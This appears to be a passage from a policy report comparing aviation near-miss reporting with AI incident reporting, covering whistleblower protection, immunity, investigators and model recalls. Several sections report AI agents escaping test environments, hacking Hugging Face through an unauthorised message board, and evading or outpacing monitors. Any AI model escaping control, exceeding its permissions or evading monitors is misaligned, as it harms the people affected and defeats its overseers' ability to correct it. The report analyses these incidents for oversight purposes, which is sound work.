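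There may also be a company between the developer and the deployer. In the emergency call centre, one company might have trained the language model and another might have built the ranking software on top of it, while the emergency service would be the deployer. The dispatcher who caught the misranked heart attack is the closest equivalent to a pilot, because dispatchers are professionally trained and can override the software. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about chest pain has neither advantage. A duty to report could reasonably cover the dispatcher, but it would make no sense for the chatbot's user, who may never find out that the answer was wrong.

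### The manufacturer's duty as a model

For faults in an AI model itself, the aircraft manufacturer's reporting duty is the better starting point. Such a fault is more like an aircraft design defect than an event on a particular flight, because every copy of the model has it and any customer might run into it. The developer could learn of the fault from a test, a complaint or a log, so a duty to report it would not depend on a trained witness. The duty would also suit a system in which companies file one report per fault.

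The weakness of requiring companies to report their own defects is that they have to admit the defects exist. Wei and Heim report in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that when the US road safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents car manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave misleading answers and argued that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for exactly the problems the regulator had identified.

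Aircraft manufacturers have less room for this because pilots, mechanics and airlines report separately. An AI law would also need a second source of reports, and deployers are the obvious choice. The AI Act already requires deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider, and then to the authorities. A near-miss duty could use the same route. Deployers' reports would also catch faults that arise only in use, such as an emergency service switching off the prompt that asks dispatchers to check a low ranking.

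An AI law could also follow aviation by specifying who must report, such as the head of safety testing, the engineer who answers monitoring alerts and whoever approves a release. An engineer could then tell a reluctant manager that the law required a report. But AI engineers have no licence or agreed training that defines what they should recognise as a near miss, and a company might blame a junior employee for its own failure to report.

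AI staff also have less collective support than aviation staff. Some of the FAA's voluntary programmes are partnerships with labour unions, and Wei and Heim describe unions as virtually non-existent in the AI industry. A personal duty to report would therefore be fair only if it came with strong protection for staff.

### Who notices when an AI system nearly causes harm

The best-known figure on detection comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The study used Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. It compared hundreds of thousands of incidents linked to services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives business customers access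 to OpenAI's models, with an equal number from other cloud services.

Part of the gap is probably due to the AI services being new. Of these services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The AI services had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors caught, compared with 74 for other services. The share of incidents that people report may well have fallen since early 2024 as monitoring improved.

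The figure also covers one company and counts service faults rather than near misses. Chen and colleagues classed about half of the most severe AI incidents as slow or failing services and more than a third as failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved a model that ran normally but returned bad output, the category closest to a misranked heart attack. Users often had to report those cases themselves. A near miss may give users nothing to complain about, so the study can't show how many near misses people or monitors overlook.

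About 11% of the monitors' alerts about AI services were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of the reports from people. But people's reports more often went to the wrong team first, and engineers took longer to resolve them. A company that wants to find near misses needs both monitors and reports from people, plus enough staff to read what comes in. Sidhu and colleagues point out that large numbers of alerts create work for the people who check them.

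People who notice a warning may not act on it. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI saw its models leaving their test environment in late May 2026 and let the evaluation continue. The company missed some warning signs before the July breach and failed to act on others, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). The May escape would have been well suited to a near-miss report because somebody had seen it and it came before the serious damage.

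Accounts differ on who noticed the breach. OpenAI states in its technical report that it detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI's staff noticed something odd before they understood it.

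OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours early. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what it was looking for, and replaying one attack can't show how often the monitors would raise false alarms on an ordinary day.

Outsiders may be the only people who can notice some failures, especially when many users are each harmed slightly. But they rarely go to the authorities. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A company that sells an AI product will therefore often hear of a failure before the model's developer does. The law could require the seller to pass on complaints that suggest a dangerous fault.

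### Just culture without a pilot's slip

Just culture was designed for human mistakes. In the call centre, the software was wrong even though the dispatcher did everything right. Perhaps nobody at the developer made a slip either, as may have been true of GPT-4o's flattery. But people chose how to build the model, and they may fear for their jobs if they report its errors. If their choices were reasonable given what they knew, just culture would protect them as it would a captain who misreads a sign.

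Reasonable conduct would be harder to judge in AI engineering than in aviation. In aviation, people's conduct is judged against their experience and training, and licences and manuals provide some concrete standards for doing so. AI engineering has few settled procedures, so a court or arbitrator would struggle to tell an ordinary error from gross negligence. A company could help by recording in advance who may approve a risky test and what they must check first.

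A commercial decision needs different treatment. Suppose an executive shortens a safety test to meet a launch date, although two engineers object. The engineers should keep their protection if they report what happens next, but the company should have to answer for its deliberate choice. The executive made an honest error of judgement if they weighed the risk carefully and got it wrong, but would be close to losing the protection of Regulation 376/2014 if they dismissed an obvious danger.

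Malicious users are the easiest case in principle. A person who tricks a model into helping with a cyberattack acts wilfully and should not gain immunity by reporting the attack afterwards. The staff whose filter failed to stop it may have made only an ordinary mistake, or none, and the authority needs their account of how the attacker got through.

Outside researchers also attack AI systems on purpose, to find flaws before criminals do. A rule that denied protection to anyone who deliberately defeated a safeguard would discourage them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers.

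### Three protections that often get confused

A promise to "protect reporters" can mean that their employer may not punish them, that the company will not face fines or lawsuits, or that nobody else may see the report. One protection cannot replace another, because an injured person's lawyer can still demand the report when only the reporter's job is protected, and confidentiality does not help an engineer whose manager already knows who wrote it.

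| Protection | EU aviation law | AI law in the EU and California |
|---|---|---|
| Employee against employer | Strong, except in cases of grave misconduct | Limited to certain employees or certain kinds of report |
| Company against fines and lawsuits | Partial: authorities may not use reports to assign blame, but injured people may still sue | Very little |
| Report against disclosure | Strong, although criminal law can override it | Partial: confidentiality in the EU, and an exemption from public-records requests in California |

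EU aviation law is strongest on the first and third because it treats the reporter as a person rather than a company. The bar on proceedings over inadvertent breaches might sometimes help an airline too, but it was hardly meant to give companies general immunity. California's exemption does not settle whether a court could order a company to hand over its own copy of a report. Wei and Heim advise lawmakers to decide such points in advance, because people and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as main reasons for not reporting.

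### What protects AI employees now

In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024), but the employer still decides what to do about concerns raised through a hotline.

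California's SB 53 now protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not use contracts or policies to stop these employees from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

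Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and give a monthly update on each investigation. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

These rights are strong, but they cover few people. An engineer outside the safety teams who discovers a near miss by accident would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Even a safety researcher might not qualify if the near miss could have destroyed one customer's data but was far from causing a catastrophe.

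Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current employees. They may report internally or go straight to an authority, and need only reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true. The recipient must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the employer dismisses the person who reported, it must prove that it did so for reasons other than the report.

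But the directive protects reports of breaches, including likely ones, and a near miss is not necessarily a breach. The AI Act's main rules for software that sorts emergency calls do not apply yet, so a developer's employee who reported the misranked heart attack today might have no breach of the Act to cite. A pilot who reports a hazard to the airline does not have to show that anyone broke a rule.

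Whistleblower laws are also designed for people who accuse someone else. Much of aviation's best information comes from people describing their own mistakes, and neither SB 53 nor the directive stops an employer from punishing an engineer for the mistake itself. To get such reports, an AI law would need limits on employers closer to those in aviation.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

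The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers (summarised in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 9 October, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

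The researchers dispute this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In their joint letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

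OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the messages or the findings of OpenAI's investigation.

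SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is correct, because METR and Redwood Research are not public authorities and are not among the recipients the law lists. Aviation law has a similar limit, since it protects only reports made through the employer or an authority. An AI law that relies on outside evaluators would therefore need to protect employees who speak to them and set clear rules on what those employees may share.

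The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up whichever side is right, since colleagues know that three safety researchers lost their jobs but can't see the evidence. The researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissal had already made staff less willing to disagree openly. Their fear is plausible, since Wei and Heim cite research showing that people fear reprisals even when a reporting system is anonymous. The members of Congress asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, but an employer's promise is a poor substitute for an independent body that can examine the evidence.

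### Should a company that reports gain immunity?

AI companies have good reason to fear that others will use their disclosures against them. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). OpenAI had admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and state lawyers presented that number as evidence that the known attacks may be only a small part of the problem.

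In another case filed the same month, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The plaintiffs rely on reported incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. They want court orders rather than damages, so immunity from fines would not by itself have protected the companies.

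Withholding information carries a legal risk as well, though a cautious lawyer might conclude that companies should disclose as little as possible. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of and by sending redacted documents, though these are still allegations.

The main objection to immunity is that companies could use it to avoid responsibility. A developer might report a dangerous flaw, leave it in place to protect its revenue, and then claim protection when someone is hurt. Developers can profit from risks that other people bear, unlike a pilot, who gains nothing from lining up with the wrong runway and would be on board for the crash. Fear of consequences can also make companies more careful. A study by Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches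 to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly through deterrence.

Supporters of protection reply that punishment can also reduce the information available. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of court proceedings. The survey measured stated intentions, and companies may behave differently from physicians. Companies that expect litigation may also keep fewer records, which would make later investigations harder.

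A law can protect the report without excusing the conduct. The authority could agree not to use a near-miss report as evidence for a fine, but still be free to prove the breach from logs, witnesses or an inspection. Since a near miss hurts nobody, no victim would lose a claim. If the company then failed to fix the fault and the fault later injured someone, the protection should end, and the victim should be able to use the report to show that the company knew about it.

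The objection is convincing against full immunity, but much less so against this narrower rule. Some companies would escape a fine for carelessness that only their own report had revealed. That seems worth accepting to learn about a fault before it hurts anyone, but not if the fault has already hurt someone.

Protection alone would probably not persuade enough companies to take part. NASA runs a confidential reporting programme for American railways, modelled on its Aviation Safety Reporting System, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022. AI developers compete fiercely and are already reluctant to share technical details about their models. Limited protection would therefore work better alongside a duty to report than in place of one.

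## Who would receive AI reports and act on them

When an airline reports a runway incursion and proposes a fix, the national authority can see the airline's analysis and must monitor what the airline does. If the response falls short, Article 13(8) of the European Union's 2014 regulation requires the authority to ensure that the airline does more. For example, if the second airline in the invented runway incursion responded to the misread taxiway sign with a single email to its pilots, the authority could insist that the airline change its briefings. EU law gives AI authorities similar powers, but they have little experience of using them. The state offices that receive AI reports in California and New York cannot order a fix.

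### What happens to an aviation report after filing

The authority does not have to investigate every report in detail, and under EASA's guidance on the regulation, it can close some on receipt. It should look at these again if the company sends a follow-up, or if a second report of the same event casts doubt on the first assessment. When someone reports directly to the authority instead of to an employer, the authority must analyse the report and decide on any action itself.

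The authority must send each report to the European Central Repository within 30 days of entering it in the national database. It has two months to add the results of any analysis and follow-up. Aviation regulators and safety investigators throughout the EU can read the whole repository online. In some cases, an authority must also directly alert its counterpart in another country, such as when a company there has not dealt with a known problem.

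Sharing reports matters because one country may see only a case or two of a particular fault. Analysts from the Commission, EASA and the national authorities work in a network to look for patterns across states. If crews in four countries misread the same design of taxiway sign, each national authority might blame the crews, but the network's analysts could notice that the sign design was the same in every case.

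If the problem is in the aircraft, EASA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that covers every aircraft of the affected type. In November 2025 it issued an emergency directive for the Airbus A320 family, four weeks after a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down in flight, injuring passengers. Airlines had to replace or modify a flight-control computer before the affected aircraft carried passengers again. About 6,000 aircraft needed the change, which for most meant returning to an earlier software version. EASA can also issue a directive for a defect that has not yet hurt anyone.

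### Why investigators are separate from regulators

Regulation 996/2010 requires each EU member state to have a permanent safety investigation authority that is independent of the aviation regulator. The regulator may have certified the aircraft, licensed the pilots and approved the airport. If one of those decisions contributed to a crash, a regulator that led the investigation would be judging its own work.

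Investigators can enter the site, take the flight recorders and interview witnesses, but they can only recommend changes, not order them. The recipient of a recommendation has 90 days to describe what it is doing in response or explain why it is not acting. BEA could therefore recommend that Nice airport change its runway lights, but only a regulator could require the change.

The separation between regulator and investigator is looser for occurrence reports. The European Union lets each member state decide whether its regulator, its investigation authority or another independent body receives them. In every case, investigators have full access to the national database, which helps them find incidents that deserve an investigation. Under the same arrangement for AI, a country could have companies send near-miss reports to a body with no power to fine them.

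A formal investigation can weaken the protection of the original report. According to EASA, authorities may not normally give occurrence reports to courts. But once investigators open a case under Regulation 996/2010, a court or other designated authority may order disclosure if it decides the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. Reporters can therefore be least sure of confidentiality when they report the most serious near misses.

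### The offices that would receive AI reports

Four kinds of public body have the main roles under the AI laws of the EU, California and New York.

| Body | What it receives | Can it order a fix? | Reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities in the EU | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems | Yes, including a recall | Probably none under Article 73, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet |
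| EU AI Office | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, through the Commission | At least two notifications from OpenAI |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | No | First annual summary due from January 2027 |
| An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents | No | None, because the duty starts in January 2027 |

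Market surveillance authorities already check products such as toys and machinery. Under the AI Act, they must respond to a report of a serious incident within seven days. They can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. The Act requires member states to give them enough staff with a deep understanding of AI, but it does not specify a number. A small country may struggle to find specialists in medical triage, credit scoring and recruitment software all at once.

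The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but they also worked on research, innovation and the rest of the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or appoint outside experts to do so. OpenAI's two notifications concerned the German wiki and the break-in at Hugging Face, and neither case shows how the AI Office would handle a steady flow of near misses.

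SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, to review companies' reports and let members of the public submit their own. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature and other agencies, but only the Attorney General can enforce the law, by suing for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York also leaves enforcement to its Attorney General. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws give states a reasonable way to learn about dangerous models but little means of correcting them.

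A receiving office may learn little under a narrow reporting duty, as California's experience in 2026 shows. SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The Attorney General had to subpoena OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). After the hack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A subpoena can produce more detail than a reporting form, but a prosecutor must first know that something happened.

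Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. Other governments have already copied the law's definitions, and if the Office of Emergency Services merely files the reports it receives, they could copy that practice just as easily.

### Who could compel a fix

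The software in the emergency call centre could have a fault that makes it rank some heart attacks as minor, and hundreds of centres could be using it. Once the high-risk rules apply, a market surveillance authority could order the provider to correct the software, stop selling it or recall it, normally within 15 working days. Such an order is the closest AI equivalent to an airworthiness directive. But the authority would have to learn of the fault first, and Article 73 would not require a report until a patient had come to serious harm.

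If the fault lay in a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the Commission could ask the developer to reduce the danger, restrict the model or recall it. A developer that refused could face a fine. But before the Commission can require measures against a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated grounds for concern. That could take much longer than the four weeks between the JetBlue incident and EASA's directive, because the model has no approved design to compare its behaviour with.

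California would have to persuade a judge to order changes. The state's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI asks for an injunction as well as penalties, so a court could in principle order the company to change how it tests its models. SB 1047, the broader bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but only the copies under their control.

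A developer that hosts its own model can carry out an authority's order faster than an airline can, since one change on its servers reaches every customer. But grounding an aircraft is inconvenient and safe, whereas shutting down a model may endanger people who depend on it. For example, an emergency call centre that suddenly loses the software it uses to rank calls may respond to emergencies more slowly. Before ordering a shutdown, an authority would therefore need to know who uses the system and whether they can manage without it. It could collect this information through near-miss reports.

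### Recalling a model that anyone can download

The AI Act defines a recall as returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. None of these works well for an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developer may not know who has a copy and cannot disable copies it doesn't host.

Software controls do not solve the problem either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while people use them. Fifteen already had a commercial technical basis, but many of them work through the platform that hosts the model and are less effective when users run the model themselves. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its built-in safeguards.

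Authorities could still tell hosting sites to remove the faulty version and cloud companies to stop offering it, which would reduce the number of new users. They could also order identifiable deployers to stop using it. A hospital or emergency service running an open-weight model would probably comply, much as airlines comply with directives, but criminals who had already downloaded the model would not.

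Aviation regulators can reach every aircraft of a type because each one has a registration and an operator, and needs a valid certificate to fly. Private copies of an AI model have none of these. A near-miss report is therefore far more useful before the model's weights are published, when the developer can still fix the model or decide not to release it. Current reporting duties are weakest at that stage because it is unclear how far the AI Act covers testing before release.

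### Should AI have its own investigators?

The argument for independent AI investigators resembles the one behind Regulation 996/2010. A company that investigates its own model has an interest in finding an explanation that makes it look good. A regulator may also have a conflict of interest if it approved the company's safety plan or ignored an earlier warning. The independent agency that CSET recommends would avoid both conflicts.

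The Hugging Face case gives some support to this view. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating a hack over several days through an unauthorised message board. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator thezvi (2026) found this outside report far more revealing than OpenAI's own technical report, which he thought mostly confirmed what was already known and contained little about the company's decision-making or safety culture. This is one reader's judgement of one incident, but it fits what one would expect from aviation's separation of roles.

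METR is still not equivalent to BEA. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence and staff to act as a check on Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority METR has there. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such ties could disqualify an auditor. The objection is fair, but it supports having a public investigator with a legal right of entry rather than leaving companies to investigate themselves.

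The staff time required is a more serious objection. METR's assessment of the pace of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, ten investigators working every week of the year could complete about nineteen such studies. An incident investigation might be shorter, but an AI investigation body would still have to choose its cases, as aviation's do, and leave most near misses to the company and the regulator.

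Investigators would also need access that companies are reluctant to give. They would need system documentation and access to the system itself, as well as the logs that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep. The developer would have to preserve the exact version involved, because an updated model may not repeat the mistake. Investigators could work on the company's premises to reduce the risk of a leak.

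If investigators have no legal right of access, the company decides where the inquiry stops. During METR's work at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Expertise may be the hardest thing to obtain, since many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work. Aviation manages a similar problem by letting manufacturers' engineers advise an investigation but not run it. An AI investigator could do the same, but would need enough specialists of its own to notice when the company's advice was self-serving.

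### How much should stay secret?

European aviation keeps its occurrence reports from the public, and EASA interprets the regulation as forbidding authorities to share them with the press. Each member state must publish an annual safety review with anonymised totals, trends and the action it has taken, and may also publish individual reports without names. However, investigators publish full reports on accidents and serious incidents, usually naming the airline, so anyone can read about Nouvelair's approach to Nice.

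Anonymised summaries would protect AI companies less well than airlines, because hundreds of airlines operate in Europe but only a handful of companies build frontier models. A summary that mentioned an agent escaping from a cybersecurity test would point to two or three companies, and journalists could probably work out which one was responsible. Totals for the whole industry would be safer, but with so few companies, each could subtract its own incidents and learn something about its rivals.

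Aviation's rules on sharing data with competitors might also be too strict for AI. A manufacturer can generally see other companies' data only in anonymised or aggregated form, and only if the data concern its own field of activity. AI models from different companies often share weaknesses, such as following malicious instructions hidden in a web page, so a developer would need enough technical detail about a rival's near miss to test its own model for the same fault.

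Some details are dangerous to publish. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its monitoring did not reach all use of its agents and that there were simple ways to turn it off. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version to keep them out of search indexes and training data, since a future model might otherwise learn how to avoid its own monitors. The blogger considered this reasonable but a notable gap in transparency. Aviation has no real counterpart to this risk, because aircraft do not learn from published accident reports.

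But secrecy also makes outside reviews harder to check. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the internal version of that report. The public cannot see that version, so readers cannot check the review against the same evidence. The review was also fairly light, and Anthropic could veto it or remove any part, although it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

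METR later obtained better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose the removal and say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. An AI reporting law could adopt this rule for its public summaries. The summaries would still omit a dangerous flaw, but readers would know if the flaw had changed the authority's conclusion.

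The rule has limits. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the separate assessment of its research, because that evidence might have helped other developers move faster. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement, especially when there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

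Cotra's argument is strong for evidence about how dangerous a model is, but weaker for instructions for defeating a particular safeguard. The authority should see both unredacted. Other developers could receive the technical details once they can protect themselves, and the public could receive them after the safeguard is fixed, as often happens with ordinary software flaws. A public authority, not the company that filed the report, should decide what to withhold, and commercial embarrassment would not be a good enough reason to withhold anything.

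### Using AI to process the reports

A receiving office also has to keep up with its reports. EASA received about 18,000 reports in 2024, including follow-ups, from the organisations it oversees. In the presentation *AI and Data 4 Safety*, Powel, EASA's head of safety data management, said that reporting across the member states had doubled in eight years but staffing had not. Powel did not expect staffing to catch up.

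EASA responded by developing AI tools for the most repetitive work, which it planned to finish in 2025. One set extracts the main topics from a report, writes a summary and fills in required fields such as the type of aircraft. Another highlights what has changed when a company sends an update. A third proposes a score under the European risk classification scheme. Staff still have to check the results. Simpler changes had already saved time, such as online forms that automatically fill in details linked to the reporter's login.

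AI tools should classify similar events more consistently than many tired people would. Powel worries that they may also smooth the data so much that important information is lost. Serious accidents often come from unusual events, or from ordinary ones that combine in an unusual way, and a tool trained mostly on routine reports could put an unusual report in the closest familiar category. Some airlines already use AI to prepare their reports, so one model may summarise an event and another may then summarise that summary.

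This problem would be worse for an AI authority. A developer might use its own model to write the report on that model's failure, and the authority might then use a product from the same company to read it. The authority could reduce the risk by keeping the original logs, using a model from a different developer, and having people read a random sample of the reports its tools had marked as unimportant.
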